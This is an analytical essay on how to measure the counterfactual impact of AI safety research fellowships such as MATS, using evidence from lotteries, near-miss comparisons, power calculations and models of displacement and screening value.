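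Adjusting for the number of co-authors reduced the workshop's estimated effect on publications from 1.6 papers to 0.6, but did not reduce its effect on top-journal papers. The lottery did not assign co-authors, and a woman who writes more papers for any reason will tend to gain more co-authors. The adjustment could therefore remove part of the effect of better advice, so the drop does not show that co-authors account for most of the extra papers.

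### Summer programmes of different lengths

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) compares three versions of a selective summer programme run by an unnamed elite technical university in the north-eastern United States. The programme is for high-school students, mainly from groups underrepresented in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). One version lasted six weeks on campus, one lasted a week, and the third ran online for six months with a five-day visit.

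Each year from 2014 to 2016, the university's outreach office screened more than 2,000 applicants and passed 600 to 750 of them to a committee, which ranked them. The highest-ranked students entered a lottery among the three programmes, so each of them got a place in one. Most of the others entered a lottery that gave them either a place in the online programme or no place. Cohodes and colleagues followed everyone until six years after high school.

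| Offer | Students | Started at the host university | Any four-year degree | Degree from an elite college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No place | 1,073 | 6% | 77% | 43% |
| Online | 472 | 9% | 81% | 52% |
| One week | 308 | 12% | 86% | 58% |
| Six weeks | 231 | 22% | 80% | 54% |

Cohodes and colleagues adjusted these percentages for the lottery each student had entered. Only the comparison between the online programme and no place comes from a pure lottery, because few students who might have gone to campus could end up without a place. To compare the campus programmes with no place, they used the online students, who appear in both lotteries, as a link. This works if the online programme helped stronger and weaker applicants about equally. They found little sign that its effect differed between these groups, but the campus results are less certain than the online ones.

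The six-week campus programme did not clearly produce better results than the one-week version. Both raised the share of students who earned a STEM degree by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points from a base of 52%, while the online programme raised it by about 3, which could be chance. The one-week programme had the largest estimated effect on graduation and cost about $2,000 per student, compared with $15,000 for the six-week one. With only a few hundred students in each group, Cohodes and colleagues could not rule out a moderate advantage for either campus programme, but they found no evidence that the effect grows in proportion to programme length.

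The longest programme had a much larger effect on who attended the host university. Its students were more likely to apply there (78%, against 32% of the controls) and, if they applied, to get in. Cohodes and colleagues suspect that the university treated the six-week programme partly as a signal of quality, though the extra admissions could also reflect what students had learned. Anthropic's fellowship is similar in that the company both trains the fellows and decides whether to hire them. Such a fellowship could have a large effect on who joins the company but a much smaller one on who joins the field.

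Cohodes and colleagues think the programs helped mainly by increasing students' knowledge about applying to college. Students with offers applied to better colleges, and their graduation rates rose about as much as expected from the colleges they chose, except among the six-week students, whose rates rose less than expected. Students with offers reported better study habits but showed no clear improvement on a calculus question or in confidence. This evidence about how the programs helped is much weaker than the degree records because it comes partly from surveys in the first autumn, which 85% to 90% of students with offers answered, compared with 65% of the controls.

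Many applicants who lost the lottery went to other summer programmes, including some at other universities, so the experiment probably understates the difference between a summer programme and none. Of those offered a place in the online programme, 77% accepted, and the university gave no places to the control group. A 4-point rise in graduation among those with offers therefore implies a rise of about 5 points among those who attended, provided that an offer made no difference to people who declined it.

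Robles had studied earlier cohorts of the six-week programme without a lottery, adjusting for what the applications recorded. That study found higher enrolment at the host university, more STEM degrees and a higher graduation rate. The experiment supports the first two results, but its estimated gain in graduation is only 2 to 3 points and could easily be due to chance. Selection may have produced some of the earlier gain in graduation, although the two studies cover different years.

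### Cash for Nigerian businesses

Winners of YouWiN!, a national business plan competition in Nigeria, overestimated what the prize had done for them. McKenzie could check their beliefs because the organisers had drawn many of the winners by lottery from the semi-finalists. McKenzie's paper *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017) reports that almost 24,000 people entered and that the lottery allocated $34 million in grants of about $50,000 each, which implies nearly 700 winners.

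Surveys over five years showed that winning led more people to start firms, helped more firms survive, and raised sales and profits. It also raised the chance of having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points, a large effect in a country where most firms consist of the owner alone. The cash prize is the most natural explanation, although winning a famous competition may also have impressed customers and lenders.

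The Chilean accelerator gave companies a similar sum, but the near-miss comparison found no detectable effect of money and office space. The results may differ because Nigerian entrepreneurs had fewer other ways to raise capital. The Chilean estimate also covers only companies near the admission cutoff, while the Nigerian lottery included a wider range of semi-finalists. The first explanation suggests that a fellowship stipend matters most to people who could not afford to take part without it.

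McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, used the same competition to test how well anyone could predict which entrants would succeed. Judges' scores for the business plans had no correlation with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. The judges scored only people who had already passed an earlier round, so range restriction may explain part of this lack of correlation. A few facts about the entrants, such as age, gender, ability and industry, had some predictive value, but machine learning barely improved on simple models, and no method predicted much. The results resemble the weak predictions in MATS's data and suggest that finalists for a competitive programme may differ less in their prospects than their scores imply.

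### How the lotteries compare with the near-miss studies

The experiments, like the near-miss studies, show that a programme can have large effects with little contact time, as CeMENT and the Chilean entrepreneurship school both did. Neither result proves that a 12-week fellowship works, but together they suggest that its short length doesn't rule out an effect.

Both kinds of study also found larger effects on where people end up than on whether they get in. The summer programmes hardly changed whether students went to college, since 88% of the controls enrolled immediately, but they sent many more students to elite colleges. CeMENT did not raise the overall tenure rate but did raise the rate at top departments. Similarly, getting off an elite college's waitlist had little effect on average earnings but a large effect on the chance of reaching the top 1%. A fellowship could likewise affect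 where people work in alignment more than whether they enter the field.

The Dutch grants advanced people's careers without a detectable effect on publications, while CeMENT improved both. Advice may improve research in a way that money and prestige do not, but these two studies are not enough to establish this, because the Dutch comparison concerns people close to a funding cutoff and CeMENT's estimates are imprecise.

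The advantage of a lottery over a cutoff is that it measures the effect on everyone in the draw, not just on the weakest people admitted. But programmes often exempt their favourite applicants from the draw. The summer programmes exempted several applicants in 2014, and YouWiN! chose only some of its winners at random. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest candidates, for whom a fellowship's mentors may have the highest hopes.

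Random assignment doesn't account for displacement either. A CeMENT participant who got tenure at a top-50 department may have taken a job that would otherwise have gone to an economist who never applied to the workshop.

None of the 17 AI safety talent programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published results from a lottery.

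## The study that has not been run on alignment fellowships

Thomas-Walters ended her audit by proposing that each programme compare its fellows with applicants who nearly got in. All 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, and she pointed out that they score the rejected applicants and keep their contact details, so the comparison is possible. Readers of the audit suggested a lottery, which would be a stronger design, and Ryan Kidd of MATS explained why MATS was reluctant to hold one.

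### Following up past applicants

In the simplest version of the study, a programme would take the scores it gave past applicants, pick out the people just above and just below its admission cutoff, and look up what they did next. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the second would be whether they had published research. Both are usually visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the programme would not need a survey.

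If enough applicants were near the cutoff, an evaluator could use a regression discontinuity, as the studies of Dutch grants and Chilean start-ups did. Otherwise, the evaluator would compare admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission. Most cohorts are small, so Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool several programmes. That would give a more precise estimate of what fellowships do on average, but much less information about any one programme.

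The choice of cutoff at MATS greatly affects how many people a study would need. In summer 2026, applicants reached the last stage mostly on their composite score, but only 126 of the 804 who reached it (16%) got an offer. If attending raises entry to the field by 15 percentage points, applicants just above the cutoff for that stage would be only about 2 points more likely to enter than those just below it. A study at that cutoff would need roughly 40 times as many people as one at a cutoff that guaranteed a place.

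The final decision offers a better comparison, but each stream ranks its own applicants, so no single score separates those who got in from those who didn't. An evaluator could instead compare people who got an offer from a stream with people the same stream waitlisted.

There is also a larger group of near misses. Of the 519 people MATS counted as ranked by at least one stream or invited to a work test or interview, 330 were never ranked. Adding these 330 to the 63 on the waitlist makes the comparison group six times as large but less similar to the fellows, because mentors had looked closely at the 330 and preferred someone else.

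A fellow who does the 12-week programme and a 12-month extension has about three months left to find a job before the 18-month date. If the extension counts as full-time AI safety work, MATS could raise its measured effect by paying its own alumni. If it doesn't count, some fellows will look as if they have dropped out. It would be sensible to report the result both ways.

Thomas-Walters also suggests measuring the time to a person's first role in the field, which would directly test whether a fellowship speeds up entry. In the 2024 MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months. An evaluator could check such claims against how long narrowly rejected applicants took to publish.

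### Consent, definitions and blind coding

Applicants gave their information so that a programme could decide whether to admit them, and research into their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a programme should either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document why it has a legitimate interest in using the data without asking. Either way, it should replace names with codes before the analysis and report nothing about individuals. She recommends adding a consent checkbox to the application form for future cohorts. Kairos is already building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, which could provide much of what a pooled study needs.

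Asking past applicants for fresh consent can bias the comparison. People who left the field after a rejection have little reason to answer an email about it, so the near misses who consent may be the ones who did well. That would make the programme look less effective than it is. A consent checkbox on the application form largely avoids this problem, because applicants tick it before they know the result.

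One commenter recommended publishing timestamped outcome definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. ARENA's success rate could be anything from 0% to 96% depending on how success is defined, so an evaluator who chose the definition afterwards could get almost any result. Another commenter worried that a programme could run the whole study privately and release its data only if it liked the answer. Announcing the study publicly before the evaluator looks up anyone's career would make that harder to do unnoticed.

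The people who classify careers also shouldn't know who attended the fellowship. LinkedIn profiles often list it, so someone else would have to remove it from each profile, along with any paper written during it. Fellows may be easier to trace than rejected applicants, since the programme stays in touch with them. If the evaluator can't find a quarter of the narrowly rejected applicants and counts them as having left the field, the programme will look more effective than it is.

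### A lottery among near-tied applicants

A commenter with experience in global health thought the retrospective study would be a big improvement but still fairly weak evidence. They suggested that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants in a single round, and follow both those admitted and those turned away for three to five years if it wants to measure acceleration.

Randomising among all the best applicants would mean turning away some people whom mentors badly want. Another commenter still thought a lottery could be fair, guessing that if a programme has 100 places, the ranking of its best 200 applicants is largely noise. If mentors don't accept that, a programme could admit its clear favourites as usual and draw lots only among applicants whom mentors cannot confidently separate. Those who lost the draw would become the comparison group.

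Some people would still find a lottery among tied applicants unfair, because the one the panel would have ranked first could lose. One commenter replied that a lottery might feel fairer than a ranking if the programme explained the rules in advance and admitted how little confidence it had in the order. The commenter also suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified but lost the draw.

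Offering the certificate would be kind to applicants, but it would change what the study measures. If employers treated it like admission to the programme, both groups would have the credential, and the gap between them would reflect only skills, contacts, funded time and commitment. Without the certificate, the gap would also include the effect of the credential. A programme should therefore offer certificates only if it wants to know whether it does more than certify people, rather than what its total effect is.

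Another suggestion was to assign applicants at random to one of several programmes, much as the STEM summer schools did. Everyone would get a place, so fewer people would object. But the study would show only whether one fellowship works better than another, not whether any of them works better than no fellowship.

### How many people a study would need

Suppose that 50% of near-miss applicants enter the field and that attending raises this to 65%. When a lottery assigns the places, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

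n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so 5% of studies of a programme with no effect would appear to find one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so 80% of studies would detect a real effect of this size. The formula gives about 167 people per group, or 334 in total. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different formula, which yields 170 per group.

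As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 57.5% would take nearly 700 people per group.

The same formula shows what MATS could detect with cohorts the size of summer 2026, again assuming that 50% would enter the field without the programme:

| Comparison | Admitted | Not admitted | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
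|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for about half the places in one cohort | 60 | 60 | 24 points |
| One cohort's offers and waitlist | 126 | 63 | 21 points |
| Two cohorts' offers and waitlists | 252 | 126 | 15 points |
| One cohort's offers and everyone else its streams ranked, tested or interviewed | 126 | 393 | 14 points |

*Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, from the World Bank's Development Impact blog, gives a shortcut that comes within two points of all these figures. The shortcut multiplies 1.4 by √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the two group sizes.

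Only the first row involves random assignment. In the other three, the formula accounts for chance but not for selection, which could easily produce a 14-point gap between the applicants mentors chose and those they interviewed but rejected. The last row is therefore probably the most biased, even though it looks the most precise.

A regression discontinuity deals with selection better, but it needs many more people. David McKenzie, who studied the Nigerian business competition, explains why in Development Impact's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*. Everyone with a high score gets in and everyone with a low score doesn't, so it is hard to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of whatever the score measures. If an evaluator fits straight lines to all the data, the sample must be larger than a lottery's by this factor:

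1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's score and whether they were admitted. When scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, ρ is about 0.80 and the factor is 2.75. When scores are spread evenly, ρ is about 0.87 and the factor is 4. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a US government report from IES, gives a similar figure for schools. In its main example, a regression discontinuity design needs 114 schools, compared with 42 for random assignment.

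These factors are optimistic, because the relationship between scores and careers may not be a straight line. Evaluators usually allow for this by ignoring people far from the cutoff, which discards data. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used four published education studies and found that a study then needs 9 to 17 times the sample of a randomised trial.

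| Design | Multiplier | People per group to detect a 15-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 167 |
| Discontinuity, bell-curve scores, all data | 2.75 | About 460 |
| Discontinuity, evenly spread scores, all data | 4 | About 670 |
| Discontinuity, mainly people near the cutoff | 9 to 17 | About 1,500 to 2,840 |

At a multiplier of 4, the study would need about as many people as there are on the offer lists and waitlists of seven MATS cohorts, or about 16 cohorts at a multiplier of 9. Both figures assume that everyone above the cutoff attends and nobody below it does. If crossing the cutoff raised attendance by only 60 percentage points, the sample would need to be nearly three times as large. Development Impact gives an example in which a randomised trial with 264 people has the same power as a regression discontinuity with 6,568.

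Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If most of their programmes took part in a pooled study, one year might provide enough fellows for a regression discontinuity at the lower multipliers. A lottery would require far less cooperation. Three MATS cohorts, now about a year's worth, could each supply 60 people per group, enough to reach the 167 needed in each.

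A smaller study could still be useful, as long as nobody treats a statistically insignificant result as proof that the programme failed. With 60 people per group, the margin of error is about ±18 points, so if attenders were ten points ahead, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +28 points. That range is wide, but it is narrower than the −20 to +80 points compatible with an 80% placement rate alone. A funder could reasonably use such a result to rule out very large effects while waiting for more data.

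### Ryan Kidd's defence

Kidd first said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It does not aim for every hire to be someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, though Kidd says many are, including Sara Price at Anthropic. MATS therefore selects the strongest applicants it can and gives them as much support as possible.

Kidd also argued that people this strong would presumably go somewhere better if they could. MATS pays less than a full-time job at an organisation such as Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute, and carries less prestige. A fellow who chose MATS probably had no such offer.

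This is decent evidence that fellows expected MATS to be better than their other options at the time, but it doesn't show how long those options would have stayed worse. Someone without a job offer in May might have one by October. If the purpose of MATS is acceleration, it needs to know how long that delay would have been, and comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection could measure it.

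Discussing randomisation, Kidd described mentors rather than fellows as MATS's main client. MATS doesn't pay mentors, and the best ones want to work only with the best applicants. Mentors make the final choices, and MATS cannot force them to take a fellow. Kidd also thought it would be unwise to try, because strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

This is a good reason not to impose a lottery, but MATS could still run a voluntary one. A mentor who has one place left and likes two applicants equally could let MATS toss a coin. Most streams rank few people, so each would contribute only one or two ties, and some mentors would surely refuse. The result would apply only to the mentors who agreed. But MATS could ask how many mentors would take part before ruling the idea out, and nothing in Kidd's reply suggests that it has asked.

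Kidd expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within a few years, and so also argued that "every MATS cohort counts". In Kidd's view, slightly worse fellows could waste the time of the most important mentors and do lasting harm. Kidd compared the situation to wartime and asked whether some equivalent of the challenge trials that researchers proposed for COVID-19 vaccines could give answers much faster.

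Thomas-Walters replied that the wartime comparison supports her design, because a retrospective study would not randomise anything, change a mentor's choice or make any cohort worse. She is right, and this seems to answer the objection for past applicants. Looking up the 189 people on one cohort's offer list and waitlist would take about 32 hours at ten minutes per person.

The objection is stronger against a lottery, but only if mentors can tell which of two similar applicants will do better. Otherwise, choosing by lot does almost no harm. But if mentors can tell, near-miss applicants are worse than fellows, and the retrospective study will overstate the programme's effect. MATS can therefore rely less on the cheaper retrospective study when a lottery would do more harm.

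Kidd also said that MATS has no good way of measuring its counterfactual impact quickly enough to be useful. Its most important results are new research organisations, leading roles in safety teams and field-defining research. These typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, which is a long wait if the field has only a few years.

With a new lottery, an evaluator would have to wait to see whether applicants find work, but they could start studying past applicants now. People who applied for summer 2024 have had more than two years to find work, and MATS has already analysed application data from that cohort.

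As a faster alternative, Kidd suggested asking a panel of experts to judge what fellows produce by the end of the programme. But MATS's reviews of research plans bore almost no relation to whether fellows later published, so a panel's opinion might not predict much either. Kidd also proposed a database of everyone working in AI safety that charts how they got there. It would be useful for many purposes, but it would leave out people who tried to enter the field and failed, and their outcomes are essential for estimating what fellows would have done without MATS.

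Finally, Kidd doubted that the answer would change much. It might show how fellowships compare with other ways of reducing AI risk, but many of those already have plenty of funding. It might also show how cost-effective AI safety is compared with other causes, or lead staff such as Kidd to work on something more valuable.

The commenter who proposed the lottery thought it would reveal more than that. It might show that the programme helps people find jobs but not better jobs, or that it keeps people out of capabilities research, and MATS could change what it offers in response. The answer is also worth more than Kidd allowed, because MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year and has just moved to three cohorts. Even a modest change in its plans would be worth many times the cost of the study.

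### Other objections

A person who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good's bootcamps said that ML4Good runs a bootcamp mostly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. This may be the hardest problem for a study at the admissions cutoff, which would compare the 15th-ranked applicant with the 16th and have no comparable applicants for the top three.

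Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without a programme, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. She thinks a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know the effect on those applicants, though she accepts that it may not be the right figure for deciding whether the programme should exist.

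Her reply works for entry to the field but not for what people do after they enter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brilliant fellow would do research worth 100 units without the programme and 110 with it. Someone near the cutoff would do research worth 5 units if they entered the field, and the programme raises their chance of entering by 15 percentage points. The programme adds 10 units through the brilliant fellow and an average of 0.75 through the marginal one, a more than 13-fold difference, even though it didn't change whether the brilliant fellow entered. If impact is this uneven, a study of entry at the cutoff could miss most of a programme's value.

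It is less clear that organisers can tell who the top few will be. The ML4Good commenter could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. But Lawrence Chan obtained ratings of 60 junior researchers, and the two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the best researchers are that hard to identify, some of them will be near the cutoff, though any one study would include too few to measure their effect.

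The same commenter objected that some cutoffs aren't arbitrary. ML4Good may set an absolute standard, find that 15 of 100 applicants meet it, and run a bootcamp for 15, though it would have taken 25 if 25 had qualified. This isn't a serious problem for a near-miss study, as the commenter agreed, because the 15th and 16th applicants are likely to be similar. A standard fixed before anyone reads the applications may even be better, since nobody can move it to let in a favourite. But an absolute standard makes a lottery difficult, because if everyone who qualifies gets in, no qualified applicants are left to form a comparison group.

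A commenter who hires technical staff in industry worried about the scores because panel members can use the same label for different qualities, and what they mean by it can drift as the panel changes. In one of the commenter's hiring rounds, the final scores had hidden a disagreement about what made a candidate strong. The commenter suggested checking how much panellists' scores differed for the same application, and asking each panellist to write down separately what they were looking for.

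Those checks would be worth doing, but a regression discontinuity only requires that the score decided who got in, even if it measured merit poorly. If scores were pure noise, the cutoff would work like a lottery. Drift is a bigger problem when pooling rounds, because an 80 from one panel may not be equivalent to an 80 from another. The evaluator can address much of this by measuring each score from its own round's cutoff and comparing people only within rounds.

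Many rejected applicants also apply to MATS again, and some get in. Others join a different fellowship. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) argues that rejection letters should at least direct people towards ways to improve their skills or programmes that suit them better. This is good advice for the applicants, but following it would make them a worse comparison group.

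If a quarter of the near misses later attended an equally good fellowship, a true effect of 15 points would appear as about 11, and the study would need nearly 300 people per group instead of 167. The 11-point figure correctly measures what one programme adds to a field that has many others, but it underestimates the effect of attending a fellowship compared with attending none. An evaluator can estimate both effects by recording which applicants later attended a fellowship.

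Rejection could also bias the result the other way. In the Dutch grant study, people who narrowly lost were less likely to apply for the next grant. If rejection from MATS discourages people in the same way, the gap between fellows and near misses will include the harm of rejection as well as the benefit of attending.

One commenter thought this measurement was a waste of money this early. They were confident the programmes work, or at least "certainly aren't hurting anyone", and would rather pay a good manager to improve them. But the American job-training programme may have reduced young men's earnings even though most of them said it had helped. A fellowship could also do harm by delaying someone's first research job.

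### Asking employers about displacement

Even a perfect lottery would not show whether alumni took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this person hadn't applied. Managers may misjudge this, but they have just compared the candidates, which most alumni cannot do.

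She would also collect data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each. An extra qualified applicant probably adds to the field if safety organisations often fail to fill research jobs, but if they have several excellent candidates for every post, a fellowship may mostly change which of them gets it. Even then, as one commenter pointed out, the programme could save employers time by identifying strong candidates.

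### MATS's search for an impact analyst

MATS has conceded that its understanding of its impact is too qualitative. In autumn 2026, it advertised for an impact analyst who can avoid confusing selection effects with real impact. The analyst will study which research bets have succeeded and how fast MATS should grow. The job includes checking careers data with help from random samples of informed evaluators and combining old records from the admissions system.

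Thomas-Walters's study would need those records. But the advertisement describes collecting fellows' outcomes and doesn't mention following up applicants MATS turned away. Without a comparison group, even an excellent record of fellows' careers would give MATS only a better measure of its placement rate.

The advertisement gives two closing dates, 21 September and 20 November, so MATS may have extended its search. Kidd also said in the discussion of the audit that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. As of early December 2026, MATS does not appear to have published that analysis or any comparison of its fellows with rejected applicants.

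## What this means for research projects valued as training

Mentors and funders have to choose projects without knowing how much fellowships change alumni's careers. Suppose a fellow proposes to repeat a known experiment on a newer AI model. A few specialists will probably read the paper and hardly anyone will build on it. People who back such a project often argue that its main value is in training the fellow, who will become a researcher and do better work for years afterwards.

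The argument that a minor project is worthwhile as training may be right, but a high placement rate doesn't support it. If the fellow would have become a researcher anyway, the project's benefits are only the minor paper and whatever time the fellow saved, not the years of later work. The argument holds only if the project has a training effect large enough to justify the mentor's time.

### A model of a project's value

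A simple model adds up what a project contributes:

Value = research output + added researchers + acceleration + screening value − mentors' time

Every term is in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year of full-time work by a typical alumnus in the field.

- Research output is what the project itself contributes, minus what the fellows would have produced in the same weeks without it.
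- Added researchers is the number of fellows × (A − C) × the years each one works in the field. As before, A is the share who enter the field and C is the share who would have entered anyway.
- Acceleration is the number of fellows × C × the time each one saves.
- Screening value is what employers gain from learning who is good, beyond the hires that the two previous terms already count.
- Mentors' time is the research the mentors would otherwise have done.

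If 80% of a project's ten fellows enter the field and 75% of the ten would have entered anyway, the project adds half a researcher, or 2.5 researcher-years assuming each added researcher works for five years. If the other 7.5 people each enter six months sooner because of the project, that adds another 3.75 researcher-years.

| Would have entered anyway | Added researchers | Their work over five years | Acceleration | Total |
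|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 30 | 1 | 31 |

Someone who counted only placements would credit the project with 40 researcher-years (eight people for five years) in every row. That is about a third too high in the last row and more than six times the correct figure in the first.

C matters most here, since each ten-point fall in C adds 4.5 researcher-years, while an extra month of acceleration adds about 0.6 at most. But when C is high, acceleration makes up most of the remaining total, and the six-month figure is somewhat doubtful. Only 10% of alumni in MATS's 2024 survey said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months. If the fellowship instead delayed people's first jobs by three months, the total in the first row would fall from 6.25 to about 0.6.

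The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) presents a more elaborate model of this kind. The Center, a nonprofit, estimated how much research students would do over their careers with and without each of four programmes, then adjusted for their ability, their topics and how soon they would do the work. It estimated that its summer course for undergraduates produced 19 adjusted research years per million dollars, compared with 340 for undergraduate research stipends. The course scored low mainly because the Center thought it would make little difference to what students later worked on. The Center acknowledges that most of the inputs were quick guesses, and the ranking depends on them.

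The Center also treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, an added researcher's five years are worth about 3.4 years of research done today. The total in the first row falls to 5.4, and acceleration makes up more than two-thirds of it. People who think the best safety research must wait for more advanced AI would value later research more than earlier research.

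The remaining drawbacks and benefits look small unless mentors' time is worth much more than an ordinary researcher's. At five hours a week per fellow, ten fellows would use 600 hours of mentors' time in 12 weeks, or 0.3 of a working year. The Center for AI Safety counts a professor as ten research scientists. If a mentor's year is worth ten ordinary ones, those 600 hours are worth 3 researcher-years, almost half of the 6.25. At one hour a week per fellow, the minimum MATS tells applicants to expect, the mentors' time would be worth 0.6 researcher-years.

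The fellows together put in about 2.4 years of work. If that work is worth a quarter as much as their later research, the project's output adds the equivalent of 0.6 years of later research. This may be an overestimate, since half of MATS's summer 2023 scholars said they might otherwise have done independent research.

### When alumni take other people's jobs

The figures so far assume that nobody else would have done the alumni's work. If an alumnus displaces an equally good candidate for a job, the field gains no research from that hire. The displaced candidate may find another safety job, but might displace someone else by taking it. The chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field.

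Displacement also affects acceleration, because an alumnus who starts a job six months early may be doing six months of work that another person would have done. The next table shows the totals if other people would have done none, half or four-fifths of that work.

| Would have entered anyway | No displacement | Half displaced | Four-fifths displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.25 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
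| 50% | 17.5 | 8.75 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 31 | 15.5 | 6.2 |

A project that brings in most of its fellows but has heavy displacement is worth about as much as one that brings in very few but has no displacement. Suppose half the work is displaced, the project's output adds 0.6 researcher-years, and its mentors' time subtracts 3. The project in the first row is then worth only about 0.7 researcher-years before any screening value, and the one in the last row is worth about 13.

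Displacement matters even when the alumnus is the better candidate. If the runner-up would have done 70% as much useful work, hiring the alumnus adds only the remaining 30%. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but the small fraction who have what employers want tend to get several offers. It also reports that the best candidate is often significantly better than the second-best, and that organisations may struggle to fill senior posts. If so, displacement is low for the strongest alumni and much higher for those who resemble the runners-up.

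Alumni who start organisations can create jobs instead of taking them. In 2023, MATS responded to the complaint that there were too few jobs for its alumni partly by citing three who had founded teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. One founder could create enough jobs to make up for many alumni taking jobs that others would have filled, though the new organisation may recruit from other safety teams.

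Nobody has measured displacement in AI safety, but economists have measured it elsewhere. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a scheme that helped young, educated French people find work. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then randomly chose who got it. This let them check whether people without help did worse where many of their competitors had it.

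After eight months, people assigned to the scheme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce or where most competitors were also well educated. The scheme seems to have had very little net benefit.

Fellows compete with other educated people, but in a growing field. An evaluator couldn't easily copy the French design, which compared 235 separate markets, because alignment researchers apply for jobs in many of the same places.

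### Are junior researchers scarce?

Displacement should be low if organisations can't find enough junior researchers. But Weronika Żurek, who reviewed publications on hiring in the field up to April 2026, thinks the senior researchers who could mentor the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows of 2026 are much scarcer than the fellows themselves.

BlueDot's Dewi Erwan estimates that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. If 80% of the year's fellows found new jobs in the field, it would have to grow by between 50% and 100% in one year. The low end of that range is close to the field's past growth, which 80,000 Hours puts at 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, or about 54% a year. Some fellows also have jobs already or do two fellowships, so the field needs fewer new posts than this calculation suggests. Still, it would have to keep growing at something like its past pace from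 a much larger base, or many fellows would be competing for the same jobs.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reached a similar conclusion about mentors. Organisations often have the money to hire but not the senior staff to supervise new people, so they look for candidates who need little supervision. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for more posts. Żurek relied on these interviews, so her conclusion about mentors isn't fully independent of MATS's. She also warns that her review draws heavily on a few organisations, including MATS, and that she had been in the field for only four months.

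A shortage of mentors weakens the case for training projects because supervision time is harder to spare and employers can hire fewer alumni. But it makes a project more valuable if its fellows can soon supervise others. In the model, an alumnus who can mentor five newcomers might be worth far more than one researcher-year per year.

The people MATS interviewed also expect demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. They think experienced engineers already get more out of these systems because they can recognize badly designed code. Choosing good research questions and directing AI agents should become more important. MATS hasn't formally checked the accuracy of the forecasts in its 2024 hiring report, so the dates are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a project that mainly teaches people to run experiments could prepare them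 for jobs that will soon be rare.

Shortages of staff for non-research roles may be worse. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 fellows for research in 2026 and only about 300 for other work, although organisations struggle to hire operations staff and people to run programmes. Żurek adds that research managers are especially hard to find and don't need to be great researchers. A fellow who finishes a mediocre project and becomes a good research manager may therefore displace fewer people than one who goes on to do research.

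### Finding able people without teaching them

A project can help employers even if the fellows learn nothing. Before it starts, a safety team may not know which of ten applicants can work independently. After 12 weeks, their mentors know much more about this. If the team would have filled eight posts anyway, and this information lets it hire people who are 10% more productive on average, the gain over five years is 4 researcher-years. That is more than the 2.5 researcher-years gained from added researchers when 75% would have entered anyway.

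This screening value is clearest in an experiment on data entry, which is very different work from research. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) randomly hired 952 of 3,767 applicants for short jobs on the website oDesk and published ratings of their work. Inexperienced workers who got a job earned about three times as much over the next two months as they would have otherwise.

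Ten hours of typing can't have taught the workers much. Their prospects didn't improve while employers could see only that someone had hired them, but did improve once their ratings became public. Pallais also gave some workers more detailed reviews, which helped those who had done well and hurt those who had done badly. Information about ability seems to have mattered more than practice or the prestige of being chosen.

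Pallais then checked whether the workers she hired had displaced others by comparing job categories where she had hired many people with those where she had hired few. Total employment rose in the more affected categories, while average wages fell. The experiment had apparently created work as well as moving it between people, although she hadn't assigned the categories at random. An employer who would rather hire nobody than take a risk on a stranger may hire someone with a good review.

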